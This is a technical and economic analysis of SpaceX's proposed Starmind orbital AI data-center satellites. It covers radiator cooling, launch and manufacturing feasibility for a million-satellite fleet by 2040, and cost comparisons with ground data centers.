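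A heat pump could keep the chips cool while the radiator runs hotter, using electricity to move heat between them as a refrigerator does. Suppose the coolant is at 320 K, the radiator is at 370 K and the pump is half as efficient as physics allows. Moving 100 kilowatts of heat would then take about 31 kilowatts of electricity, which would also end up as heat in the radiator. The radiator would shrink from about 115 to 77 square meters. But AI1's solar panels produce 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz (2026), so the satellite would need another 125 square meters of them and would be larger overall. SpaceX's published design mentions only ordinary pumps to circulate the coolant.

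By contrast, *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes combined solar, chip and radiator panels that give off heat from one side at only 20 to 30 °C. Each square meter sheds about 370 watts, far less than a hot radiator, but the panels have to be large anyway to collect enough sunlight. The system has no pumps or other moving parts to fail, but its designers would have to spread the chips over a very large structure instead of packing them into a rack.

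### The space station and AI1

AI1 would have up to 110 square meters of liquid-cooled radiators that unfold in orbit, according to Tom's Hardware, which compared them with those of the ISS:

| | ISS external cooling system | AI1 as shown in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat removed | about 70 kW | 120 kW average, 150 kW peak |
| Radiator area | 422 m² | up to 110 m² |
| Heat per square meter | about 166 W | about 1,090 W average, 1,360 W peak |
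| Radiator mass | about 5.4 tons | not published |

The mass of the ISS radiators is an estimate based on Forethought's figure of about 13 watts per kilogram for radiators of that era. AI1 would remove slightly more heat than the table shows, since the rest of the satellite also uses power.

AI1 would have to shed more than six times as much heat per square meter as the ISS. Temperature explains part of the gap. The station has to keep its crew comfortable as well as cool its equipment, and its ammonia returns from the radiators at about 3 °C. With the same absorbed heat as in the earlier example, a radiator at 62 °C would shed nearly three times as much heat as one at 3 °C. The ISS radiators also have spare capacity and have to work when the station's orientation is unfavorable. SpaceX can choose a better orientation, but its design leaves much less spare capacity.

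AI1's radiator would have to average about 62 °C to shed the average power of 120 kilowatts from 110 square meters, and 79 °C at the 150-kilowatt peak. That is hot for computer cooling but not absurd. Both figures assume that the 110 square meters count only one side of each panel. If they count both sides, the radiator would have to be at about 118 °C even at average power, which is too hot for the chips.

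The higher power that Musk announced in July makes cooling harder. At an average of 160 kilowatts, the same radiator would have to run at about 84 °C, and at a sustained peak of 250 kilowatts it would reach 121 °C. Staying at 77 °C during that peak would take 188 square meters of radiator. Short peaks matter less because the coolant and panels take time to warm up. SpaceX hasn't published a new radiator area. Either the radiators have grown along with the power or the satellite couldn't sustain its peak for long. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) likewise says that such satellites in general might have to slow their chips, even with plenty of electricity, because they can't shed the heat.

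### An obstacle or an engineering cost?

Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition*, an analysis by a consulting firm, suggests that heat could be the plan's "real bottleneck", especially for satellites using several megawatts. Canales is more definite, arguing that limits on cooling, launches and chip life allow a pilot fleet at most.

Forethought considers cooling "more tractable than commonly assumed". Varma, in *Musk’s Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore’s Law Stays Slow*, agrees with the critics that orbit is a worse place than Earth to get rid of heat, but argues that what matters is the radiator's weight and whether the whole system makes economic sense. Turyshev takes a position in between, treating cooling as one of the main constraints on the design, along with power, communications and lifespan, but he doesn't claim that it rules out orbital computing.

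They all accept the same physics. Their main disagreement is over how many kilograms of radiator it takes to remove a kilowatt of heat:

| Estimate | Radiator mass per kilowatt | Radiators for 120 kW |
|---|---|---|
| ISS-era radiators, according to Forethought | 77 kg | 9.2 tons |
| Turyshev's range | 5–25 kg | 0.6–3 tons |
| Varma's assumption | 3.3 kg | 0.4 tons |
| Future radiators, according to Forethought | 2.8–5.9 kg | 0.3–0.7 tons |

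At the ISS figure, the radiators would weigh about three times as much as SpaceX's entire three-ton satellite, but at the optimistic figures they would make up a modest share of its weight. Varma assumes a panel of 5 kg per square meter at 75 °C and an amount of radiated heat that he acknowledges is favorable. Turyshev allows 2 to 10 kg per square meter, including the supporting structure and protection against punctures.

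*Design and Performance of Space Station Photovoltaic Radiators* describes ammonia radiators for the solar power modules of Space Station Freedom, the plan that became the ISS. They weighed 7.8 kg per square meter. At that weight, AI1's 110 square meters of radiator would come to about 860 kg, or 29% of a three-ton satellite. SpaceX would probably want something lighter, but it doesn't need the 13-fold to 28-fold improvement over the ISS that Forethought gives for future radiators. Much of that improvement comes from running the panels hotter.

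Some designers hope for much lighter panels. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes a 2-by-3-meter radiator that weighs about 5 kg, or less than 1 kg per square meter, and removes 2 kilowatts of heat while keeping the electronics at about 80 °C. The design is preliminary. Forethought bases its figures on prototype carbon panels and acknowledges that nobody has deployed radiators that good at the necessary scale.

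### Leaks and breakdowns

A very light radiator may not last, because tiny meteoroids and debris can puncture its coolant tubes. The risk grows with area. If a radiator had a 10% chance of a puncture during its life, one ten times as large would have a 65% chance. Turyshev therefore recommends dividing large radiators into sections that can be shut off separately, though the valves, sensors and duplicate parts add weight. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) notes that spare pumps and replaceable panels add weight too. AI1 would have backup pumping loops and shielding against meteoroids.

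Pumps can also fail. Ammonia pump modules on the ISS had serious faults in 2010 and 2013, and astronauts replaced the modules on spacewalks. Nobody will be able to replace pumps on Starmind's satellites, though a satellite meant to last about five years doesn't need to be as durable as a space station.

Starmind's small satellites avoid one difficulty of cooling a large orbital station. The commenter on Forethought's analysis calculated that such a station would need coolant pipes about a meter wide, which would be heavy and could disable the whole station if they failed. Each Starmind satellite would cool only its own rack, so adding more satellites wouldn't make any one of them harder to cool. Forrester's worry about multi-megawatt spacecraft also applies much less to a satellite using 120 to 250 kilowatts.

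### What has been tested

Pumped radiators on the ISS have removed tens of kilowatts of heat for decades, with repairs. There is much less evidence for cooling AI chips in orbit. The H100 that Starcloud ran there uses at most about 700 watts, less than 1% of AI1's average power. It needs only about 1.1 square meters of radiator, according to figures from the research firm ABI Research in SoftwareSeni's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Space-1*.

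Nobody has yet reported running a full rack of AI chips in orbit. Nvidia projects a peak speed for Kyber Galaxy, but GeekRadar found no figure in the design notes for sustained performance on an operating satellite. Partners will provide the spacecraft, solar arrays and cooling, according to Nvidia's product page. SpaceX plans to launch the first Starmind satellite with Nvidia's system in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. A convincing test would run the chips at full average power for months without slowing them, and measure how hot they get and how much coolant leaks.

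## Could a million satellites be built and launched by 2040?

SpaceX is very unlikely to have a million satellites working by November 2040. That would take roughly 2,000 to 6,000 Starship launches a year for five years. By December 1, 2026, Starship had reached orbit twice. A fleet of thousands, or even tens of thousands, is much more plausible.

### Satellites per day

The license deadlines require SpaceX to add satellites fastest in the final years. To go from 100,000 working satellites in November 2035 to 500,000 in November 2038, it would have to add about 365 a day. To add the last 500,000 in the following two years, it would need about 684 a day. SpaceX noted in its *Waiver Requests* that the FCC's usual rules would have required the complete constellation within nine years, or by 2035.

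These rates don't include replacements. If each satellite lasts five years, those launched between late 2033 and late 2035 will wear out between late 2038 and late 2040, when SpaceX would already be launching the most. It would then have to launch 821 a day instead of 684. Keeping a million in orbit after that would take 200,000 new satellites a year, an average of 548 a day.

SpaceX could spread the work more evenly by getting ahead of schedule, but it would still have to launch an average of 548 satellites a day from 2035 to 2040, because those launched before 2035 would have worn out by 2040. Launching in 2027 would give the company useful practice but wouldn't lower that average.

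Five years is only an estimate. If the satellites lasted eight years, SpaceX would need 342 replacements a day.

### Launches per year

The number of launches needed depends on the satellite's weight and the rocket's capacity. SpaceX's figures for the AI1 satellite imply a weight of 2.1 to 3 tons. The current Starship, version 3, is designed to carry 100 tons to orbit and be fully reusable, according to SpaceX's draft prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX is designing later versions to carry twice as much.

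In the table, the low case assumes the lighter satellite and the larger rocket, which gives 95 satellites per launch. The high case assumes the heavier satellite and today's rocket design, which gives 33.

| Task | Satellites per day | Launches a year, low case | Launches a year, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 100,000 by November 2035, starting in November 2033 | 137 | 530 | 1,520 |
| Reach 500,000 by November 2038 | 365 | 1,400 | 4,040 |
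| Reach one million by November 2040, including replacements | 821 | 3,160 | 9,090 |
| Keep one million in orbit | 548 | 2,110 | 6,060 |

Maintaining the constellation would take a launch about every four hours in the low case and every 87 minutes in the high case.

Even the high case may be too optimistic. Starship's capacity is a theoretical figure from simulations, and about half the satellites would go into near-polar orbits, where a rocket gets no boost from the Earth's eastward rotation. The low case also assumes that 95 folded satellites would fit inside the rocket, but SpaceX expects a Starship to carry up to 60 of its new Starlink V3 satellites.

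A million satellites would weigh between 2.1 and 3 million tons. From its founding in 2002 to March 2026, SpaceX put about 7,400 tons into orbit in roughly 650 launches. Replacements alone would require launching 57 to 81 times that mass every year.

SpaceX could meet the milestones with fewer launches by building smaller satellites. If each weighed 575 kg, like a Starlink v2 mini, 200,000 replacements a year would take 575 to 1,150 launches.

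### The 100-gigawatt goal

SpaceX has also told investors that it wants to deploy 100 gigawatts of orbital computing every year, a goal that is separate from the FCC license and even more demanding. At 100 kilowatts per ton, which SpaceX assumes its satellites will exceed, each year's satellites would weigh about a million tons. The company says launching them would take "thousands of launches per year". At 100 to 200 tons per launch, it would take 5,000 to 10,000 launches. At AI1's published 70 kilowatts per ton, it would take 7,100 to 14,300.

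One million AI1 satellites would supply their computers with an average of 120 gigawatts, so at this pace SpaceX would reach its million-satellite limit in about 14 months. If the satellites lasted five years, the fleet would eventually reach 500 gigawatts. A million satellites could supply that only if each averaged 500 kilowatts, more than four times AI1's published average. The goal requires much more powerful satellites or permission for more of them. SpaceX acknowledges in the prospectus that its timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

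### Where Starship stands

Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy with 33 engines and an upper stage with six. It first flew in 2023. Foust (2026) explained in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that SpaceX deliberately kept the first 13 flights short of orbit.

Flight 14, on September 28, 2026, was the first Starship flight to reach orbit. One of the upper stage's engines shut down during ascent, and SpaceX's commentator announced that the ship would not go into orbit, but controllers reversed that decision. The ship released 26 Starlink V3 satellites and completed nearly two orbits, fewer than planned, according to *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026). One booster engine also failed, but the booster still made a controlled splashdown.

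During Flight 15, on November 13 and 14, the ship released another 26 satellites and returned after about 22 and a half hours to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught an upper stage for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico. The booster had run low on fuel and cut short the engine burn meant to bring it back, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026).

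SpaceX has caught Starship boosters and flew two of them a second time in 2025, but those were an older version. It has not yet recovered both stages from one flight or flown an upper stage twice. Each of Starship's orbital flights carried 26 satellites, less than half the 60 that SpaceX expects the rocket to carry.

Reusing the upper stage quickly matters most for Starmind. If each upper stage could fly once a week, SpaceX would need 40 to 116 of them in service to maintain the constellation, a small fleet by airline standards. If inspecting and repairing the heat shield took two months, SpaceX would need roughly 350 to 1,000. Catching an upper stage once is an important step, but it can't show how soon that stage could fly again.

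### How many launches are allowed

About 145 Starship launches a year are approved or cleared across three sites, by Canales's calculation. The total matches the limits in US government environmental reviews:

| Launch site | Starship launches a year |
|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 |
| Launch Complex 39A, Kennedy Space Center, Florida | 44 |
| Space Launch Complex 37, Cape Canaveral, Florida | 76 |
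| Total | 145 |

Passing an environmental review doesn't by itself give SpaceX a license for every launch. All 15 flights so far have left from Texas.

If SpaceX used all 145 permitted launches a year for Starmind, it could deploy 4,800 to 13,800 satellites annually. With a five-year life, the constellation would level off at 24,000 to 69,000 satellites, too few for the 2035 deadline. Starmind would also have to share the rocket with Starlink, for which SpaceX eventually wants 100,000 V3 satellites, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Launches Starship Into Orbit* (2026). Even without replacements, launching those 60 at a time would use more than 11 years of permitted launches.

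The launch limits can be raised. Starbase's was five a year until May 2025. But maintaining a million satellites would take about 15 to 42 times as many launches as the current limits allow in total. SpaceX would probably need many more launch pads, possibly offshore, and regulators would have to accept the noise, pollution and airspace closures from launching around the clock.

### Factories, chips, solar panels and fuel

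SpaceX would also have to finish a satellite every 2.6 minutes, day and night. It is building an 11-million-square-foot factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas, according to TechSpot. The company plans to make thousands of AI satellites there, and says in its prospectus that it will be the first to manufacture satellites on the scale of the car industry.

A million satellites by 2040 isn't absurd by number alone, since a large car plant can make 200,000 vehicles a year. But between the end of March and late November 2026, the Starlink constellation grew by only about seven satellites a day, not counting replacements for retired ones. AI1 is also much heavier than today's Starlink satellites and carries a rack of the world's most sought-after chips.

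Those chips may be the hardest part to get. With 72 GPUs per satellite, 200,000 satellites a year would need 14.4 million GPUs, about 44 times the roughly 325,000 that SpaceX has agreed to make available to Anthropic in ground data centers. SpaceX told investors that it lacks long-term chip supply contracts, according to Particle News (2026). It will also have to split its chip supply between the satellites and its ground data centers, where Musk has said it could add about 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to EconoTimes.

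Terafab, the planned chip factory, could eventually ease the shortage. Its long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, about 40 times what the replacement satellites would need. Intel joined the project in April 2026, but when SpaceX filed the prospectus in June, the partners had agreed only on a general framework and had not settled timelines, milestones or spending for specific projects.

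Solar panels look more manageable, because the solar industry already works on a much larger scale than SpaceX would need. With the 150-kilowatt arrays that Quartz reported, 200,000 satellites a year would need 30 gigawatts of panels, or 50 gigawatts with the larger arrays Musk described in October. The world installed about 600 gigawatts in 2024. SpaceX couldn't simply buy ordinary panels, though, because the satellites would need unusually light ones that resist radiation.

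The main problem with propellant is getting enough of it to the launch sites. A Starship launch burns about 5,000 tons, roughly 1,100 tons of it liquid methane and the rest liquid oxygen. Even 6,060 launches a year would use less than 1% of US natural gas production. The oxygen would require the output of about 5 to 13 of the world's largest oxygen plants, so SpaceX would have to build such plants near its launch sites or bring the oxygen in by pipeline or ship.

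### SpaceX's timetable

In June 2026, SpaceX told investors it expected to begin deploying orbital AI satellites "as early as 2028". Its Starmind page gives late 2027 as the earliest date, and Musk guesses the third quarter of that year. The dates may refer to different stages, with a few test satellites in 2027 and regular deployment in 2028.

SpaceX could launch its first satellite five years late and still meet its first deadline, in November 2033. But a delay that long would then leave it very little time to go from a test satellite to 100,000.

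### SpaceX's record

SpaceX has a mixed record on its own forecasts:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011: Falcon Heavy would fly in 2013 | It first flew in 2018 |
| 2017: Two cargo ships would land on Mars in 2022 | SpaceX hasn't sent any |
| 2019: Starship would reach orbit within six months | It took seven years |
| 2022: 60 Falcon launches that year | 61 |
| 2023: 100 launches that year | 96 Falcon launches |
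| June 2026: Starship would begin delivering satellites to orbit in the second half of the year | It did so on September 28 |

SpaceX has often been years late with new rockets, but it has come much closer to its targets for flying rockets that already work. Starmind depends on SpaceX meeting both kinds of target. Starship does not yet fly routinely. SpaceX planned to begin routine flights before the end of 2026, according to KSL's *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time, deploys Starlink satellites* (2026). As of December 1, the only flight since that report, Flight 15, was still a test.

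Starlink is the best evidence in SpaceX's favor. SpaceX launched its first large batch of satellites in 2019, had the world's largest constellation within three years and now operates more than 11,000. Much of that experience would carry over to Starmind.

But SpaceX expanded Starlink using Falcon 9, which was already reliable and had reusable boosters. When Starship wasn't ready for the next generation of Starlinks, SpaceX designed a smaller version that fit on Falcon 9. Falling back on Falcon 9 would help Starmind much less. The rocket can carry about 17 tons when SpaceX recovers the booster, enough for five three-ton satellites. If all 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025 had carried Starmind satellites, they would have deployed only 825.

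Starship's launch rate would also have to grow much faster than Falcon's did. SpaceX went from 7 launches in 2015 to 165 in 2025, an increase of about 37% a year. The last two Starship flights were 46 days apart, a pace of eight a year. From that pace, the launch rate would have to grow about 75% a year for a decade to reach 2,110 launches a year by 2036, or 94% a year to reach 6,060.

The 2035 deadline is less far-fetched. If SpaceX started by late 2030, it could reach 100,000 satellites by launching 20,000 a year for five years. That would take 210 to 610 Starship launches a year, or about one to four times Falcon's total in 2025. SpaceX would need more launch permits and a very large supply of chips, and Starship would have to work roughly as designed.

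Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, which is reasonable given Starship's record and the current permits, but forecasts based on SpaceX's present launch rate have been wrong before. In 2016, Falcon 9 flew eight times and another one exploded on its launch pad, and few people would have predicted 165 launches in 2025.

Ten thousand AI1 satellites, only 1% of the authorized number, would supply an average of 1.2 gigawatts of computing, slightly more than the roughly 1 gigawatt that SpaceX's main ground data centers provided in June 2026. Launching them would take 105 to 303 Starship flights, or about one to two years of flights under the current limits.

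## Would computing in orbit be cheaper than on the ground?

At today's launch prices, computing in orbit would cost roughly two to four times as much as on the ground, and in most independent forecasts it still costs more in the early 2030s. In the four independent cost models Canales reviewed, it costs from about one and a half to more than three times as much. Much cheaper launches could close most of the gap, but SpaceX would also have to build very light and very cheap satellites.

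### What free sunlight can save

The largest cost, chips and servers, is about the same in orbit as on the ground. Forethought estimates it at $25.6 billion for a gigawatt of computing in either place, or $25,600 per kilowatt. If the hardware lasts five years, that is $5,120 per kilowatt per year.

Electricity costs far less. Running a kilowatt of computing all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, and cooling and electrical losses add perhaps 20%. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $840.

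Turyshev puts the cost of the building, with its cooling and electrical equipment, at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. The property firm JLL's 2026 average is near the bottom of that range, at $11,300, but according to New Space Economy it leaves out land and much of the equipment that AI needs. At $20,000 per kilowatt spread over 20 years, the building costs $1,000 per kilowatt each year. Staff, maintenance and taxes might add another $500.

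| Ground cost per kilowatt of computing | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $5,120 | 69% |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $1,000 | 13% |
| Electricity | $840 | 11% |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes | $500 | 7% |
| Total | $7,460 | 100% |

On these assumptions, free electricity saves 11%. The saving is smaller, 6% to 7%, in *Orbital AI Data Centers*, an unsigned online model in which electricity costs about $694 per kilowatt a year.

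Moving to orbit also removes the need for a building and most of the staff. On the ground, everything except the chips costs an estimated $2,340 a year, close to the $2,400 implied by Forethought's scenario for a grid-connected data center. To compete, SpaceX would have to build, launch and replace the rest of the satellite for less than that per year.

### The price of a kilogram

Estimates of today's launch price per kilogram differ more than fivefold. Turyshev divides the Falcon 9's list price of $74 million by a full load of 22 tons and gets $3,360. Forethought and the consulting firm BCG use about $1,500. Bain, another consulting firm, uses about $600 for the Falcon 9, which is probably closer to what a launch costs SpaceX than to what customers pay. SpaceX would launch Starmind at cost, while a startup such as Starcloud has to pay the market price.

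Starship's cost depends mostly on how often SpaceX can reuse it. Forethought assumed that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build:

| Flights per vehicle | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster 1, upper stage 1 | $95 million | 200 tons | $475 |
| Booster 10, upper stage 1 | $41 million | 180 tons | $228 |
| Booster 10, upper stage 10 | $14 million | 150 tons | $93 |
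| Booster 25, upper stage 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tons | $51 |

These payloads are larger than the 100 tons the current Starship is designed to carry. With 100 tons, the $93 case becomes $140. SpaceX has also not yet flown any upper stage twice.

On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said it wanted Starship's launch costs to be a tenth of the Falcon 9's. That would be about $336 per kilogram based on the list price, or $60 based on Bain's figure. SpaceX's public target is $100, which it has not achieved, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*.

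### A worked comparison

The yearly cost of a kilowatt in orbit, leaving out chips and servers, is roughly

cost = f · m · (L + B) / T

where m is the satellite's mass in kilograms per kilowatt of computing, L is the launch price per kilogram, B is the cost of building the satellite per kilogram, T is its life in years and f allows for failures. The assumptions are:

- **Mass:** 18, 25 or 40 kg per kilowatt. AI1 would need 18 kg if it weighed the 2.1 tons implied by SpaceX's website, or 25 kg at the 3 tons in its FCC filing, for an average of 120 kilowatts. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg and uses 40 in his cost example.
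- **Building the satellite:** $500 per kilogram of total mass, excluding chips and servers. That makes a three-ton AI1 cost $1.5 million before its computers. SpaceX hasn't published a figure.
- **Life:** five years.
- **Failures:** the satellites lose 10% of their remaining computing capacity each year, which raises the cost of the rest by 27% (f = 1.27), by Turyshev's formula.
- **Left out:** interest, ground control and Starlink's charges for carrying data.

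The table shows the yearly cost per kilowatt in orbit, excluding chips, which compares with $2,340 on the ground. The figure in brackets is the total cost including chips, as a multiple of the ground total.

| Launch price per kilogram | 18 kg per kilowatt | 25 kg per kilowatt | 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 (today) | $9,100 (1.9×) | $12,700 (2.4×) | $20,300 (3.4×) |
| $500 | $4,600 (1.3×) | $6,400 (1.5×) | $10,200 (2.0×) |
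| $200 | $3,200 (1.1×) | $4,400 (1.3×) | $7,100 (1.6×) |

At the Falcon 9's list price, computing on a 25 kg satellite would cost about four times as much as on the ground. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, computing on the lightest satellite would cost within about 12% of what it does on the ground.

Once launches are cheap, the cost of the satellite matters more than the cost of launching it. In the 25 kg case, orbit would cost more than the ground even if launches were free, because building the satellite and replacing it every five years comes to about $3,200 a year. To break even at a launch price of $200, SpaceX would have to build AI1 for about $170 per kilogram, or roughly $500,000, not counting its computers.

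### What else could change the answer

Chips are the largest cost, so leaving them idle is expensive both in orbit and on the ground. If a satellite in one of Starmind's 30-degree orbits stopped computing during the 35% of each orbit it spends in the Earth's shadow, each hour of computing would cost 54% more, chips included, and the 1.3 in the table would become 2.0. Batteries would let the satellite keep computing in shadow but would add weight.

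If the 25 kg satellite lasted eight years instead of five, its yearly cost at a $200 launch price would fall from $4,400 to about $3,200, even with the extra failures. But its chips would be eight years old by the end. Turyshev calculates that if chips on the ground do 20% more computing each year for the same power, the five-year penalty rises from 27% to 93%.

Musk told investors in August that AI models were improving so fast that even an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, might eventually do work comparable to a human engineer's. If so, old satellites could earn money for longer, but so could old chips on the ground.

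Interest makes little difference if lenders charge the same rate for orbit and the ground. At 8%, the 25 kg satellite launched at $200 per kilogram costs 22% more than computing on the ground, compared with 28% more without interest, because a long-lived building also ties up a lot of money. But lenders would probably charge a higher rate for an unproven satellite. If they charged 15% for orbit and 8% for the ground, orbit would cost 46% more. *Orbital AI Data Centers* also identifies shorter service life and the cost of capital as the main reasons orbit is more expensive.

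### Why the published models disagree

| Model | Orbit compared with the ground today | Later | Launch price for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 2.5 to 3 times | about 1.5 times in a decade, 1.1 to 1.2 at best | None found |
| SemiAnalysis | about 4 times | about 1.3 times by the early 2030s, equal in the late 2030s | Not given |
| Bain | about 1.5 times | could favor orbit by the mid-2030s | $50–100 per kg |
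| Forethought | Not given | could be equal in 3 to 5 years if Starship stays on track | about $100 per kg |

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, published its model in *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). Semafor's *The case for space data centers* (2026) gives its estimates for today and the early 2030s.

BCG estimated that owning a data center for 20 years would cost $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Chips make up about half of the orbital cost and launches about a fifth. The orbital chips alone cost more than the entire ground data center, so BCG's result depends heavily on how often chips and satellites need replacing. Even with free launches, the orbital data center would cost at least twice as much.

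In its more hopeful forecasts, BCG assumed that launch prices would fall by two thirds and satellites would become half as heavy. Computing in orbit would then cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground if 30% of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10% do. BCG may be too pessimistic about radiation. It says that unprotected electronics in low orbit can fail within 30 to 50 days, but Google's shielded AI chip took 20 times its expected five-year dose in a proton beam without permanent failure.

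Bain's estimate of a 50% premium today is the most favorable of the four, but it is hard to reconcile with Bain's other figures. Bain says that launching a 100-megawatt system at about $600 per kilogram would cost more than the computers inside. But it also says that a gigawatt would take roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 launches of about 23 tons each. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt system would weigh about 2,300 tons and cost about $1.4 billion to launch, a little over half of what Forethought expects the chips and servers to cost.

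Forethought modeled three kinds of data center on the ground and three in orbit, for a gigawatt over five years:

| Scenario | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, off the grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Ground, on-site solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, $100 per kg, servers 17% lighter | $35.0 billion |
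| Orbit, $50 per kg, servers 54% lighter | $30.3 billion |

Forethought's estimate for orbit matches the cost on the ground because it assumes cheap satellites. In its scenario with a $100 launch price, everything except the computers costs $9,400 per kilowatt over five years. The worked comparison gives about $19,000 for a 25 kg satellite at the same launch price. Nobody outside SpaceX knows which figure is closer to AI1's cost, which depends on whether SpaceX can make solar arrays and radiators as cheaply as car parts.

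Turyshev calculated that a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt could cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch before it became more expensive than the ground equipment it would replace. The Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Leaving the ground's electricity bill out of this simple calculation favors the ground, but leaving out satellites' shorter lives favors orbit by more. Turyshev didn't forecast a year for parity. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a study funded by the European Space Agency, also found orbital data centers technically feasible but not yet competitive, and left a full cost comparison for future work.

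More expensive chips would shrink the percentage gap between orbit and the ground, but not the gap in dollars, because satellites need the chips too. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) argues that rising costs on the ground will close the gap. It estimates that, before chips, a data center costs about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, and that Nvidia's next systems could push the ground price toward $100. That last figure appears to include chips. If chips cost $83 per watt in both places, the totals would be $158 in orbit and $100 on the ground, so orbit would still cost $58 more per watt.

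### Claims from companies that would profit

SpaceX told the FCC in January that orbit would become the cheapest place to run AI within a few years, according to Scientific American. In February, Musk predicted on a podcast that within five years SpaceX would be launching more AI computing each year than the total on Earth. The company sells the rockets, would own the satellites and was preparing to sell shares at the time. It later warned investors that orbital data centers might never be commercially viable.

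Google, which is developing its own orbital data centers, expects launch prices to fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. That would make launch costs comparable to energy costs on the ground, The Next Web reported. The comparison holds for a Starlink v2 mini, which weighs about 20.5 kg for each kilowatt of its solar panels. At $200 per kilogram, launching each kilowatt would cost about $820 a year over five years, nearly the same as the $840 electricity bill above. This comparison leaves out the cost of the satellites, which Google would also have to pay.

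Canales notes that Starcloud has used a launch price of $30 per kilogram, while its chief executive cited $500 in March. The lower figure is not much above the $13 minimum that Forethought calculates for a Starship launch, which covers little more than propellant and ground operations. Starcloud would have to buy launches from SpaceX or another company, which would have no obvious reason to sell them to a competitor at close to cost.

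### If the ground runs out of room

Supporters have a better argument about timing than about price. If a company can't get power or permits on the ground, an expensive data center that opens now may be worth more than a cheap one that opens years late. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by Semafor, concluded that if demand soars and public opposition blocks construction, "space becomes a necessity".

SpaceX's prospectus made a similar case to investors. US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and SpaceX treats this as a hard limit on AI, according to Eka's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026). But the slow growth is weak evidence of a limit, because demand was also flat for most of that period and power companies had little reason to build more.

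Still, speed can be worth a lot. Musk guessed in August that Nvidia's newest chips would bring in $30 to $50 per watt, apparently per year, which is at least $30,000 per kilowatt. With the 25 kg satellite and today's $1,500 launch price, a kilowatt in orbit would cost about $17,800 a year. At that level of revenue, Starmind could make money despite costing more than twice as much as computing on the ground.

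The trouble is that SpaceX is building on the ground much faster than it could in orbit:

| Date | SpaceX's ground computing capacity |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 GW |
| March 2026 | 1.0 GW |
| June 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW |
| End of 2026, planned | more than 2 GW |
| End of 2027, planned in August 2026 | closer to 10 GW than 5 GW |

The September figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), and the others come from SpaceX's August call. SpaceX has since raised its estimate for 2027 to about 13 gigawatts, according to another SemiAnalysis report, *Elon Is Doing It Again*, by Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026). They found 3.6 gigawatts under construction and identified sites for more than 9.

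The 100,000 satellites that SpaceX's license requires in orbit by November 2035 would supply an average of 12 gigawatts if all were AI1s. SpaceX hopes to have about as much computing on the ground by the end of 2027, eight years earlier. Even if it misses that target by a wide margin, the ground capacity could still come years before the orbital capacity.

SpaceX has already built data centers quickly on the ground. It opened the first cluster at Colossus, in Memphis, in 122 days and the first at Colossus II in 91, while a new 100-megawatt site typically takes about two years, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that one recent building took about five months and expect the next to take four. On the August call, Musk called ground data centers "a trivial problem" compared with large reusable rockets.

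SpaceX may also build data centers on the ground for less than the $20,000 per kilowatt assumed above. An early draft of its prospectus put the first two Colossus II clusters at $2,700 per kilowatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX removed the figure from later versions, and it evidently excludes chips. If the figure is right and SpaceX can repeat it, SpaceX's own data centers on the ground would be Starmind's toughest competitor on cost.

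SpaceX expects to be short of chips and memory rather than electricity. Musk said on the call that the "limiting factor currently is memory", and that supply was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more. The company wants projects with a combined 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027. Musk expected about 15 gigawatts to be ready on time, deliberately more than its chips would need. Satellites use the same scarce chips and memory, so while those are the bottleneck, sending them to orbit adds nothing to the world's total computing and makes each unit of computing more expensive.

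Permits also limit how much computing SpaceX can put in orbit. Environmental reviews currently allow roughly 145 Starship launches a year. Even if SpaceX used every one for Starmind, they could carry only 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts of AI1 satellites a year.

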